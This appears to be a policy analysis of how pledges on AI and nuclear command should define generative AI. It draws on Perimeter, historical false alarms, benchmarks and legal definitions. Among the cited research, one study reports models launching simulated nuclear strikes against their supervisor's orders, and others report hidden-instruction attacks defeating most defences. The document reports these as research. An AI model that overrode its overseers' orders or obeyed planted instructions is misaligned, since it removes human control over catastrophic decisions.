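The trigger resembles Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system the Soviets devised in the 1970s to retaliate even if a surprise attack killed their leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details.

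On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, it was a rehearsal of Perimeter. The general staff sent a message containing part of the unlocking codes to a radio station in the Moscow military district, which allowed the station to act without further instructions. In a real war, the station's instruments would then have monitored for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If they had detected both, the equipment would have composed a launch order and transmitted it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would have flown over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to the nuclear missiles below. In the test, one rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on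 the Kamchatka peninsula.

This process could have run on a few fixed conditions. It needed sensors, radios and rockets, but no software that learned from data.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

Witnesses disagree about whether the system could launch the rockets on sensor readings alone, without a human. The strongest claim that it could comes from Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records him saying in December 1992 that the system would automatically launch all the remaining missiles, even if every command centre and all the leaders were gone. Light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would together trigger it, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake could set it off by accident, he answered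 that it was switched off and was meant to be activated only in a crisis.

Another general, Andrian Danilevich, contradicted Korobushin. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) quote Danilevich as saying that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable" and halted their development. But several other interviewees agreed with Korobushin that the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises.

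In other accounts, a few people were part of the system. Blair described a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest was "totally automated". Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, said it was not fully automatic, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Officials had to switch it on, and it then looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and tried to contact the leaders. If nobody answered, the power to launch passed to "some junior official in a bunker", according to an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009).

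*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* largely matches Danilevich's account. In the original plan, a leader could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners rejected this because they feared they might be unable to stop the process. By this account, Perimeter was apparently never deployed in automatic form and now serves as a reserve communications channel, in which a human at a command centre orders the rockets to launch. However, missiles in silos could respond to the rockets' signal without action by their crews.

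None of this evidence settles the matter. Korobushin was well placed to know, but his interview survives only as a summary based on notes, and a Soviet official who supported the same account took part in the conversation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* states in its notes that there is almost no public information about Russian command and control. It relies partly on a later book by Blair and on Yarynich's own writings, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The system probably included a human at the stage after the sensors, but it is uncertain whether that person could refuse to launch or only operated the equipment.

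The answer affects what a pledge would forbid:

- If Perimeter was fully automatic, a pledge against machine decisions would plainly be aimed at it, but a pledge about AI could miss it because its rules were so simple.
- If a small team performed mechanical procedures, a government could say that humans were "involved", as in Bessent's last version of the Shenzhen understanding, although they decided nothing.
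- If an officer in a bunker was free to choose, a human controlled the decision, and the Lima sentence would allow the arrangement, however junior the officer was.

The United States prepared for the same situation with people instead of machines. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were similar to Perimeter's, but a human officer judged whether they were met. A human-control pledge allows this unless it also specifies which human must decide.

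Perimeter is a way to test the wording of these texts, most of which don't apply to it. Four come from Western allies or Congress, and two from meetings between the United States and China. Only the UN resolution addresses Russia, which voted against it.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, tentatively suggests that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than whether its equipment is old-fashioned or includes sophisticated AI. This is open to dispute for systems that only inform people, since some kinds of software may mislead them more easily than others. It is clearly right for systems that can release launch orders by themselves, because a crude rule in that role is at least as dangerous as an advanced model.

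### Replacing the words with "generative AI" or "all AI"

The table below shows how many of the 42 marks would change if each text kept its wording on functions but applied to only one class of technology.

| Each text applies only to | Marks that change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 11 | The trigger, warning software and classifier are not covered by any text |
| All AI, with no definition | 2 | The trigger becomes unclear under the 2022 statement and resolution 80/23 |
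| All AI that learns from data | 9 | The trigger and warning software are not covered by any text |
| All AI, expressly including rule-based software | 2 | The trigger becomes covered under section 1638 and S. 4113 |

Limiting the texts to generative AI would not add protection against any generative system. The marks for the summariser, the adviser and the sending agent would not change, since the texts that leave these systems out do so because of the steps they perform. All 11 changes would remove coverage or possible coverage. Seven of them concern the trigger, which a state could then build without breaking any of the pledges.

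"All AI" is better, but the result depends on how the drafters define it. If they left it undefined, as Congress did in section 1638, the two texts that now clearly cover the trigger would no longer clearly cover it. A definition based on learning from data, like the one RSIS uses, would exclude both the trigger and the warning software. Of the four versions, only a definition that expressly includes rule-based software would improve on the existing texts.

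Even that version would leave it unclear when the Lima sentence, H.R. 2894 and the Shenzhen understanding apply, because the main doubts there concern what it means to decide, to select a target or to be involved. It would also create a serious problem in S. 4113, which would then forbid the rule-based computers and fuzes that the existing arsenal depends on.

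## Is there good reason to treat generative AI differently?

Generative models have faults that older software lacks, and these matter most when a model summarises reports or recommends a response. These faults justify extra checks on generative models, but they don't justify limiting a pledge to those models. Much simpler equipment caused the best-known nuclear false alarms, and people also over-trust machines that don't generate text.

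### Faults that older software lacks

Warning software usually fails by producing a wrong number or label, whereas a language model can invent a troop movement, attribute it to a real source and put it in an otherwise accurate paragraph. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a test of four AI assistants, in which journalists checked more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented details, in 20%. Newer models may do better, and an intelligence agency could give its model cleaner documents than those on the open web. But answering questions about the news resembles condensing a night's intelligence reports for a leader's advisers, where one invented detail could matter a great deal.

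Generative models can also answer the same question differently each time, because they normally choose each word partly at random. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured this with nuclear questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, expanded them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that was deciding and adding sentences about the danger, and gave every prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. All five answers matched for only 43% of these prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Some of the variation may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time, but advice that depends on that order is also unreliable.

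Engineers can make a model more predictable by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but that doesn't make its advice better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, giving five matching answers for 72% of prompts, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The researchers collected no answers from human experts, so nobody knows whether officials on a panel would have agreed with each other more often than a model's answers to the same prompt matched.

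A language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, so it may follow an instruction that an adversary has hidden in a document. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from several leading AI companies, tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and against prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Isolating a nuclear network from the internet would offer only limited protection, because intelligence agencies deliberately collect what adversaries write, and that text could carry hidden instructions into the network.

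A model's advice can also shift when nobody is attacking it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, where the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are too large to put down to chance. A staff officer would have no reason to expect an instruction about the language of reasoning to change the advice.

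Some shifts of this kind may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In the benchmark by Jensen's team, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and in 10% when the United States was. The researchers do not call this difference a bias. But an official reading a single recommendation cannot tell how much of it comes from the facts of the crisis and how much from the name of the country.

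Another possible reason is that generative AI can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. Additional training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Discussing domestic politics is very different from advising on launch options, and presumably nobody would deliberately train a nuclear adviser to win arguments. But a developer might do so by accident by rewarding a model for briefings that officers liked.

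All of this is hard to test for. Engineers can run a two-label classifier on thousands of recordings and estimate how often it misses a launch or reports one that didn't happen. They cannot try every possible image, but they know every output the classifier can give. Nobody can list everything a summariser might write, and a person has to judge whether each omission matters. Even the 380,000 answers in the nuclear benchmark cover only multiple-choice questions, asked once and without follow-up. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish that language models are safe in open-ended wargames, and that nobody should use such games to inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

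### What the crisis simulations found

The most publicised evidence against generative AI comes from simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first in this series of studies. It tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations. In each run, eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, often in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one, and for GPT-3.5 they made up about 0.2% of actions when the game started peacefully.

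The exception was GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell that version, but an army that retrained a model for its own purposes could unintentionally weaken the safety training.

All five models are now obsolete, but newer ones did not obviously behave better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 later models. Some of them launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

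Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a widely reported experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

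In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller weapons. In 76%, a model threatened an all-out strike. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions.

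GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with circumstances. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look like a cautious adviser.

### What the simulations cannot show

Payne's rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory almost automatically. Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", which would give a player who believed it little reason to hold back.

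The headline figure of 95% may include a few games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counted every option scored at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use, but two of the options above that line are threats, not strikes.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. The criticism affects the count of all-out wars, but tactical strikes were far too common for accidents to explain.

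*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models yields data about the models and very little about how leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie do not find the escalation surprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and the private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. League and Dawson (2026) ran a later game between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, their paper, also describes the cause as unknown.

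A comparison across three experiments shows how much the set-up matters, because GPT-5.2 took part in all of them.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A long contest that rewards escalation | Crossed the tactical threshold in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same contest, with defeat approaching | Crossed it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | One move, a defenceless opponent, launching wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
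| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question, no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The results measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers one. Even so, they show that the model can't simply be called warlike or peaceful. In Payne's games, it mostly held back when there was no deadline, even when restraint was making it lose, but it abandoned that restraint when there was a deadline. That is worrying in an adviser, because real crises come with deadlines and a fear of losing.

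Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm is premature. They reran part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%, and an instruction to think about ways of de-escalating cut it by 57%. With that instruction, there were no nuclear attacks. But ten games with eight countries each are too few to be sure about rare events. Even if the 80 cases were independent and each country had a 2% chance of launching a nuclear attack during a game, about one in five sets of ten games would have no attacks. The experiment shows that users can steer a model towards restraint, so a careless or aggressive instruction could also steer it towards escalation.

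Escalation in simulations may not be unique to generative AI either. Rivera and colleagues cite research from long before language models existed, in which heavily computerised wargames ended in nuclear use more often than games that relied on human players. One suggested reason was that the computers could not account for the moral and human consequences of war. The language-model simulations are a strong argument against letting a language model choose a response unsupervised, but a weaker one for putting generative AI in a separate legal class, because none of them compares a language model with an older decision program in the same crisis.

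### Older machines and false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape containing a simulated attack into the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers contacted the warning sites directly and learned within minutes that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

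Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, the screens again showed incoming missiles, and the numbers kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning computers constantly sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip, which reportedly cost 46 cents, was turning some of the zeros into twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

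In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the exhaust of American missiles and reported five launches. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm to be false. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Soviet radar had detected none.

The three alarms came from wrong data, broken hardware and a natural event the designers had not allowed for. Neither a ban on generative AI nor a ban on machine learning would have prevented any of them. People caught the errors because they had other sensors and a few minutes to check them.

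Older, rule-based software fails too, but its owners can usually learn more from each failure than the owners of a language model could. Engineers traced the American alarms to a tape and a chip, then moved testing to a separate site and added checks for corrupted messages. If a language model falsely reported a missile launch, engineers could change its training or instructions, but they probably couldn't identify the part that had failed or be sure that they had fixed it.

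Classifiers are harder to repair than rule-based software, and they can be just as confident in their mistakes as a language model. In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to look for surface-to-surface missiles from images taken at one angle. When given data from another sensor at a different angle, the program was right only about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at about 90%, according to Major General Daniel Simpson. This problem would be severe for a classifier in a nuclear warning system, because engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on and would have to rely on tests and simulations.

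### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias does not depend on fluent prose. In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

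The participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake, so trained officers might behave differently. But soldiers have made the same mistake with much older technology. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had very little time to question it.

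In both cases the machine supplied only a label. A generative model can add reasons, which could make things better or worse. An officer may spot a bad reason and reject the advice, whereas a bare label gives no hint of what went wrong. But the British persuasion experiments suggest that a model can make false claims convincing, and a leader with ten minutes does not have time to check the reasons. No experiment described here tests which effect is stronger among officers in a nuclear crisis. Such an experiment would be useful, since much of the case for treating generative advisers differently from classifiers depends on the answer.

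### Could generative tools lower the risk?

Some writers think these tools could help governments handle a crisis. *AI in the nuclear fight?* (Peters, 2026) argues that AI could help people understand how a crisis might escalate, but insists that no responsible government can hand the decision on nuclear use to a computer. Elbaum and Panter add that language models can read far more material than a human staff and suggest ideas without fear or anger. For example, a staff officer could give a model the latest reports of Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack. Panda and Reddie are sceptical about AI players, but they think models could be useful as assistants that help human players think through how an adversary might respond.

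These tools would be valuable if they reminded a frightened government of a peaceful option it had missed. The nuclear benchmark offers a small test of this. The researchers reran some of the prompts with an extra choice, "None of the above", and asked for an alternative. This produced 40 proposals. For 28 of them, at least one of two experts judged the proposal closest to what the same model usually chose. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The proposals mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve. This is mildly encouraging, since more of the new proposals were peaceful than forceful, but there were few new ideas.

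The opposing argument is that a machine can narrow the choices while appearing to widen them, and that extra options do not help a president who has no time to read them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure could receive algorithm-written lists of options that leave out creative human solutions. Payne's results give this warning some support. The concessions were on the list in every game, but no model ever chose one, so a model asked to rank the options might well have put them last. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that current systems could flood leaders with information, speed up escalation and amplify people's existing blind spots.

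Officers might also use generative tools to check warnings. In 1979, a model with access to exercise schedules could have flagged that the apparent attack on the screens matched a training scenario. A multimodal model could compare a radar track, a satellite picture and a diplomatic cable faster than a team of analysts. Such checks could lead an officer to doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

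A second source is a useful check only if it is independent, as radar is of the infrared satellites. If a single model reads both and writes the assessment, an error in the model affects the interpretation of both. What looked to the officer like agreement between two sensors might be a single mistake. A planted document could have the same effect. The officer therefore still needs to see the original readings, so the model saves less time than its supporters expect.

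The argument for generative tools is strongest before a crisis. American planners write most of the launch options in peacetime, when they can question a model's suggestions and reject most of them. Matlin would object even to this peacetime use unless someone had first made an auditable case that the tool was safe. That objection is strong where a model's output goes straight into a war plan, but it seems too strict where experienced planners use the model only to look for something they have overlooked, since a useless suggestion then wastes little more than the time they take to read it.

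### Which hazards belong to which machines

| Hazard | Rule-based automation | Classifiers | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data, broken hardware, unforeseen conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users who trust the output too much | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors that nobody can trace to a written rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failure on inputs unlike the training data | No training data, but rules also fail in new conditions | Yes | Yes |
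| Different answers to the same question | Rarely | Rarely | Often, unless engineers limit the randomness |
| Invented facts in fluent prose | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden text that works as an instruction | No | No, though altered images can fool them | Yes |
| Outputs too varied to list in advance | No | No | Yes |
| Persuasive arguments for a bad recommendation | No | No | Yes |

The hazards specific to generative AI come from its use of language. It can make up facts, follow instructions planted in a document, produce arguments for a wrong conclusion and generate more kinds of output than anyone can test. These hazards mainly affect the work of informing leaders, so they justify stricter rules for a model that summarises intelligence or recommends a strike than for a classifier that labels a flash detected by a sensor. They also apply to an AI agent that sends launch orders, because hidden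 text in its input could change the orders it sends.

All machine learning systems can make untraceable errors and fail on unfamiliar inputs. A pledge that named only generative AI would not address these problems in classifiers, even though missile warnings are the kind of event for which training data is scarcest.

The risks of over-trust and faulty inputs apply to all automated systems, and so does the most serious danger, that a system launches nuclear weapons when nobody can stop it. The evidence therefore supports a rule that covers all automation, with additional safeguards for generative models, provided that drafters can define which systems count as generative.

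## Can generative AI still be defined when one model reads images, writes text and operates tools?

Governments have written usable definitions of generative AI for consumer services. These are harder to apply to a nuclear warning system, because the same model can write intelligence reports and answer a yes-or-no question about a sensor image. The most workable boundary depends on what the finished system can output, but a small change to the surrounding software can move a system across it.

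### What existing laws would do with a warning model

Suppose a warning centre shows infrared frames to a multimodal model and asks whether each one shows a missile launch. The model could describe each frame at length, but the centre's software accepts only "yes" or "no". No government wrote its definitions with such a detector in mind, and those definitions classify it differently.

In the United States, *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) defined generative AI as the class of models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content such as text, images or audio. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Because the definition covered a class of models rather than a way of using them, the yes/no detector would probably have counted as generative, even if it never produced more than one word at a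 time.

Biden's order also defined a "dual-use foundation model", which had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security. A detector with 5 billion parameters would have fallen outside that category even if officers relied on it heavily. The order also called for guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws, but exempted AI inside national security systems.

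The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on two other categories, the AI system and the general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 3*, an AI system works out from its input how to produce a result, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or new content. The yes/no detector and an ordinary trained classifier both qualify as AI systems.

Most older software falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of AI. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A launch trigger with a few fixed conditions closely fits that description, so a pledge that borrowed the EU definition would miss the most dangerous machine. Warning software with fixed thresholds would probably fall outside too. But the recital includes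 "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accordingly count expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have written down. An attack-assessment program that reasoned from 300 expert-written rules could therefore count as AI, while one that compared three readings with three thresholds probably would not, although neither learned from data.

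Some of the guidelines' other distinctions are odder. In a passage on mathematical optimisation, the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a program does only "basic data processing". By that reasoning, the age of a Cold War warning system would help to exempt it. The Commission also excludes machine learning whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that such explanations add to the confusion. The objection is fair, since an infrared classifier's status as AI could depend on how well a simpler method did on the same images. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

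A general-purpose AI model, the Act's other category, "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The drafters had mainly generative models in mind, since *Recital 99* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes large ones as "a typical example". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that critics found the definition vague, and in July 2025 the Commission added a rough numerical test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission accepts that some models that meet this test may not qualify and that some that fail it may. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (Freshfields, 2025) notes that the draft threshold was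 ten times lower and that models limited to narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, do not qualify.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained in a certain way on a large amount of data. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore be general-purpose in the EU but too small for the earlier American category.

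The EU AI Act would not restrain a European army, because its rules do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies this partly on the grounds that defence policy is subject to public international law. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 deal mainly with deadlines, banned uses and enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

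China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contain the simplest definition. They define generative AI as any model or related technology with "the ability to generate content", whether text, pictures or sound. Because the definition depends on ability, the yes/no detector would qualify as long as its model could still write. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a military warning centre.

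The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has no separate category for generative AI in its definition of an AI system. The wording, reproduced in the blog post *OECD Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is close to the EU's and lists content as one of several outputs. In its explanatory memorandum, however, the OECD accepts that people may build a model by hand and that symbolic systems, which reason from explicit descriptions, can be AI. This makes old warning software easier to count as AI than it is under the EU's recital.

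Leaving the military exemptions aside, the definitions sort three warning systems as follows.

| Definition | Warning software with fixed thresholds | Classifier trained only on infrared images | Yes/no detector built on a multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order: generative AI | No | No | Probably |
| US order: dual-use foundation model | No | No | Only if very large and good at dangerous tasks |
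| EU: AI system | Probably not | Yes, unless a very simple method does as well | Yes |
| EU: general-purpose AI model | No | No | Probably, for the model inside it |
| China: generative AI technology | No | No | Yes, while the model can still write |
| OECD: AI system | Arguably | Yes | Yes |

Definitions like these work reasonably well for civilian AI because most cases are clear and an outside authority can settle the rest. Chinese regulators have little trouble recognising a public chatbot. In the EU, the Commission can ask a company for technical documents, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. A nuclear-armed state interprets its own pledge in secret and no court can overrule it, so the state itself decides whether the pledge covers a warning model when the definition leaves doubt.

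### How a generative model becomes a classifier

The yes/no detector is easy to build. The model first cuts the infrared frame into small patches and the question "Is this a missile launch?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns both into numbers. Its layers combine these into one list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, which represents the information the model has extracted from the frame and the question to predict the next word.

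The last layer uses this list to score every token in the model's vocabulary, which often has 100,000 tokens or more. A higher score means the token is a more likely continuation. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

To write a report, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, often hundreds of times. To classify a frame, the software needs only one round. It looks up the scores for "yes" and "no" and ignores the others. If "yes" scored 2.0 and "no" scored 0.5, then:

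P(yes) = e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82

The remaining 0.18 goes to "no". The software compares the result with a threshold that people have chosen. This frame would trigger an alert at a centre that set the threshold at 0.5, but not at one that set it at 0.9.

The 0.82 measures only how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no", not the chance that a missile is in flight. Before the restriction, "yes" might have had a probability of 0.32 and "no" 0.07, with the rest spread over other ways to begin the answer, including "Unclear". Restricting the model to two words hides this uncertainty. Engineers would have to run the detector on many frames with known labels to learn how often a score of 0.82 is right.

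Engineers can also build the change into the model itself. Each token's score comes from its own row of numbers in the last layer, so they can delete every row except the two for "yes" and "no". If each row has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, this cuts the layer from 400 million parameters to 8,000. The model can no longer write a sentence, but its earlier layers are unchanged. More often, engineers replace the last layer with a new two-label layer and train it on labelled frames. Anyone who kept the old layer can put it back in minutes, as long as nobody has retrained the rest of the model.

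Deleting a generative model's last layer to turn it into a classifier takes almost no computing but removes almost all of the model's generality, so a rule based on computing effort would not cover the change. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission wrote that rule to allocate responsibility, not to distinguish classifiers from generators.

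A language model is also a kind of classifier. It assigns one of 100,000 labels to the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The European Commission accepts that content "may be understood from a technical perspective" as a sequence of predictions or decisions, but says content has its own category because it is so common in generative systems.

An AI agent operates tools by writing a short structured command, which ordinary software then executes, so tool use adds nothing fundamentally new. The same model can therefore label a flash in an image, describe it for the duty officer and send an alert. Its instructions and the software that receives its output determine which of these it does.

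### Three real systems near the boundary

IBM and the European Space Agency released TerraMind, a foundation model for satellite data, in April 2025. Jakubik and colleagues trained it on radar images, optical images, elevation maps and other data about the same places. They hid parts of the data and had the model predict them, so it can generate a plausible radar image from an optical one. Many users only need a simpler product, such as a map of flooded land. To make one, they keep the part of the model that reads images, add a small layer that assigns labels and train the result on examples. This flood mapper counts as a generative model if the definition depends on how it was trained, but as a classifier if it depends on what it produces.

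TerraMind can also combine the two, using a technique its developers call "thinking in modalities". The model first generates a kind of data it has not received, then uses it to help choose the label. A military version might generate a synthetic radar image before reporting a launch, and the officer would see only the label. *The EU AI Act Footnotes (3)*, a 2025 blog post on odd legal boundaries, gives a simpler example of the same difficulty. A large multimodal model and a small specialised one can both divide an image into regions, but only the large one is a general-purpose model under EU law.

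Generative AI can also shape a classifier without being part of it. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues wanted to find good educational web pages in 35 languages. Large language models judge such pages well but are too expensive to run on billions of them, so the researchers had the models score a sample. They then trained much smaller programs, which output a number and cannot write text, to imitate those scores.

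A military that lacked labelled infrared recordings might be tempted to do the same. If the language model mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust, the small classifier would learn to repeat the error that Soviet satellites made in 1983. A pledge limited to generative AI would probably not cover the classifier, because no generative model would be running when it raised the alarm. One could argue for leaving it out, since it cannot make up text or follow instructions hidden in a document. But it would still repeat the language model's mistakes, and an inspector who examined only the classifier might never learn where they came from.

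Hao, Zhang and Fan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a third kind of system in 2025. A user describes a planning problem in ordinary words, such as how a coffee company can buy, roast and ship beans at the lowest cost. A language model turns the description into goals, constraints and computer code, and passes them to a solver, a conventional program that searches systematically for the best answer. On nine kinds of problem, the system succeeded about 85% of the time with the language models available at the time, compared with 39% for the best alternative.

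The solver reliably solves the problem it receives, but the language model may have stated that problem wrongly. In a strike plan, the model might leave out an instruction to spare a city, and the solver would then correctly solve a problem that lacks that instruction. This risk is relevant to military work because the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which began in March 2025, aims to combine language models with simulation software to help staffs plan operations.

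Such a pipeline is hard to classify because a program with no generative AI produces its final plan. That program may not count as AI in the EU either. The European Commission's guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques in one passage, but in another they exclude a chess program that evaluates positions by a standard search method. Biden's order dealt with mixed systems more cleanly by defining an AI system as any tool that "operates in whole or in part using AI", so one AI component was enough to qualify.

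### Five ways to draw the line

Drafters could define generative AI by its architecture, its training objective, its output, its generality or its measured behaviour.

Architecture is the least promising basis for a definition, because a network's design reveals little about how people will use it. Most language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A definition that named transformers would miss image generators with other designs and whatever replaces transformers. It would also wrongly include many plain image classifiers that are built on transformers.

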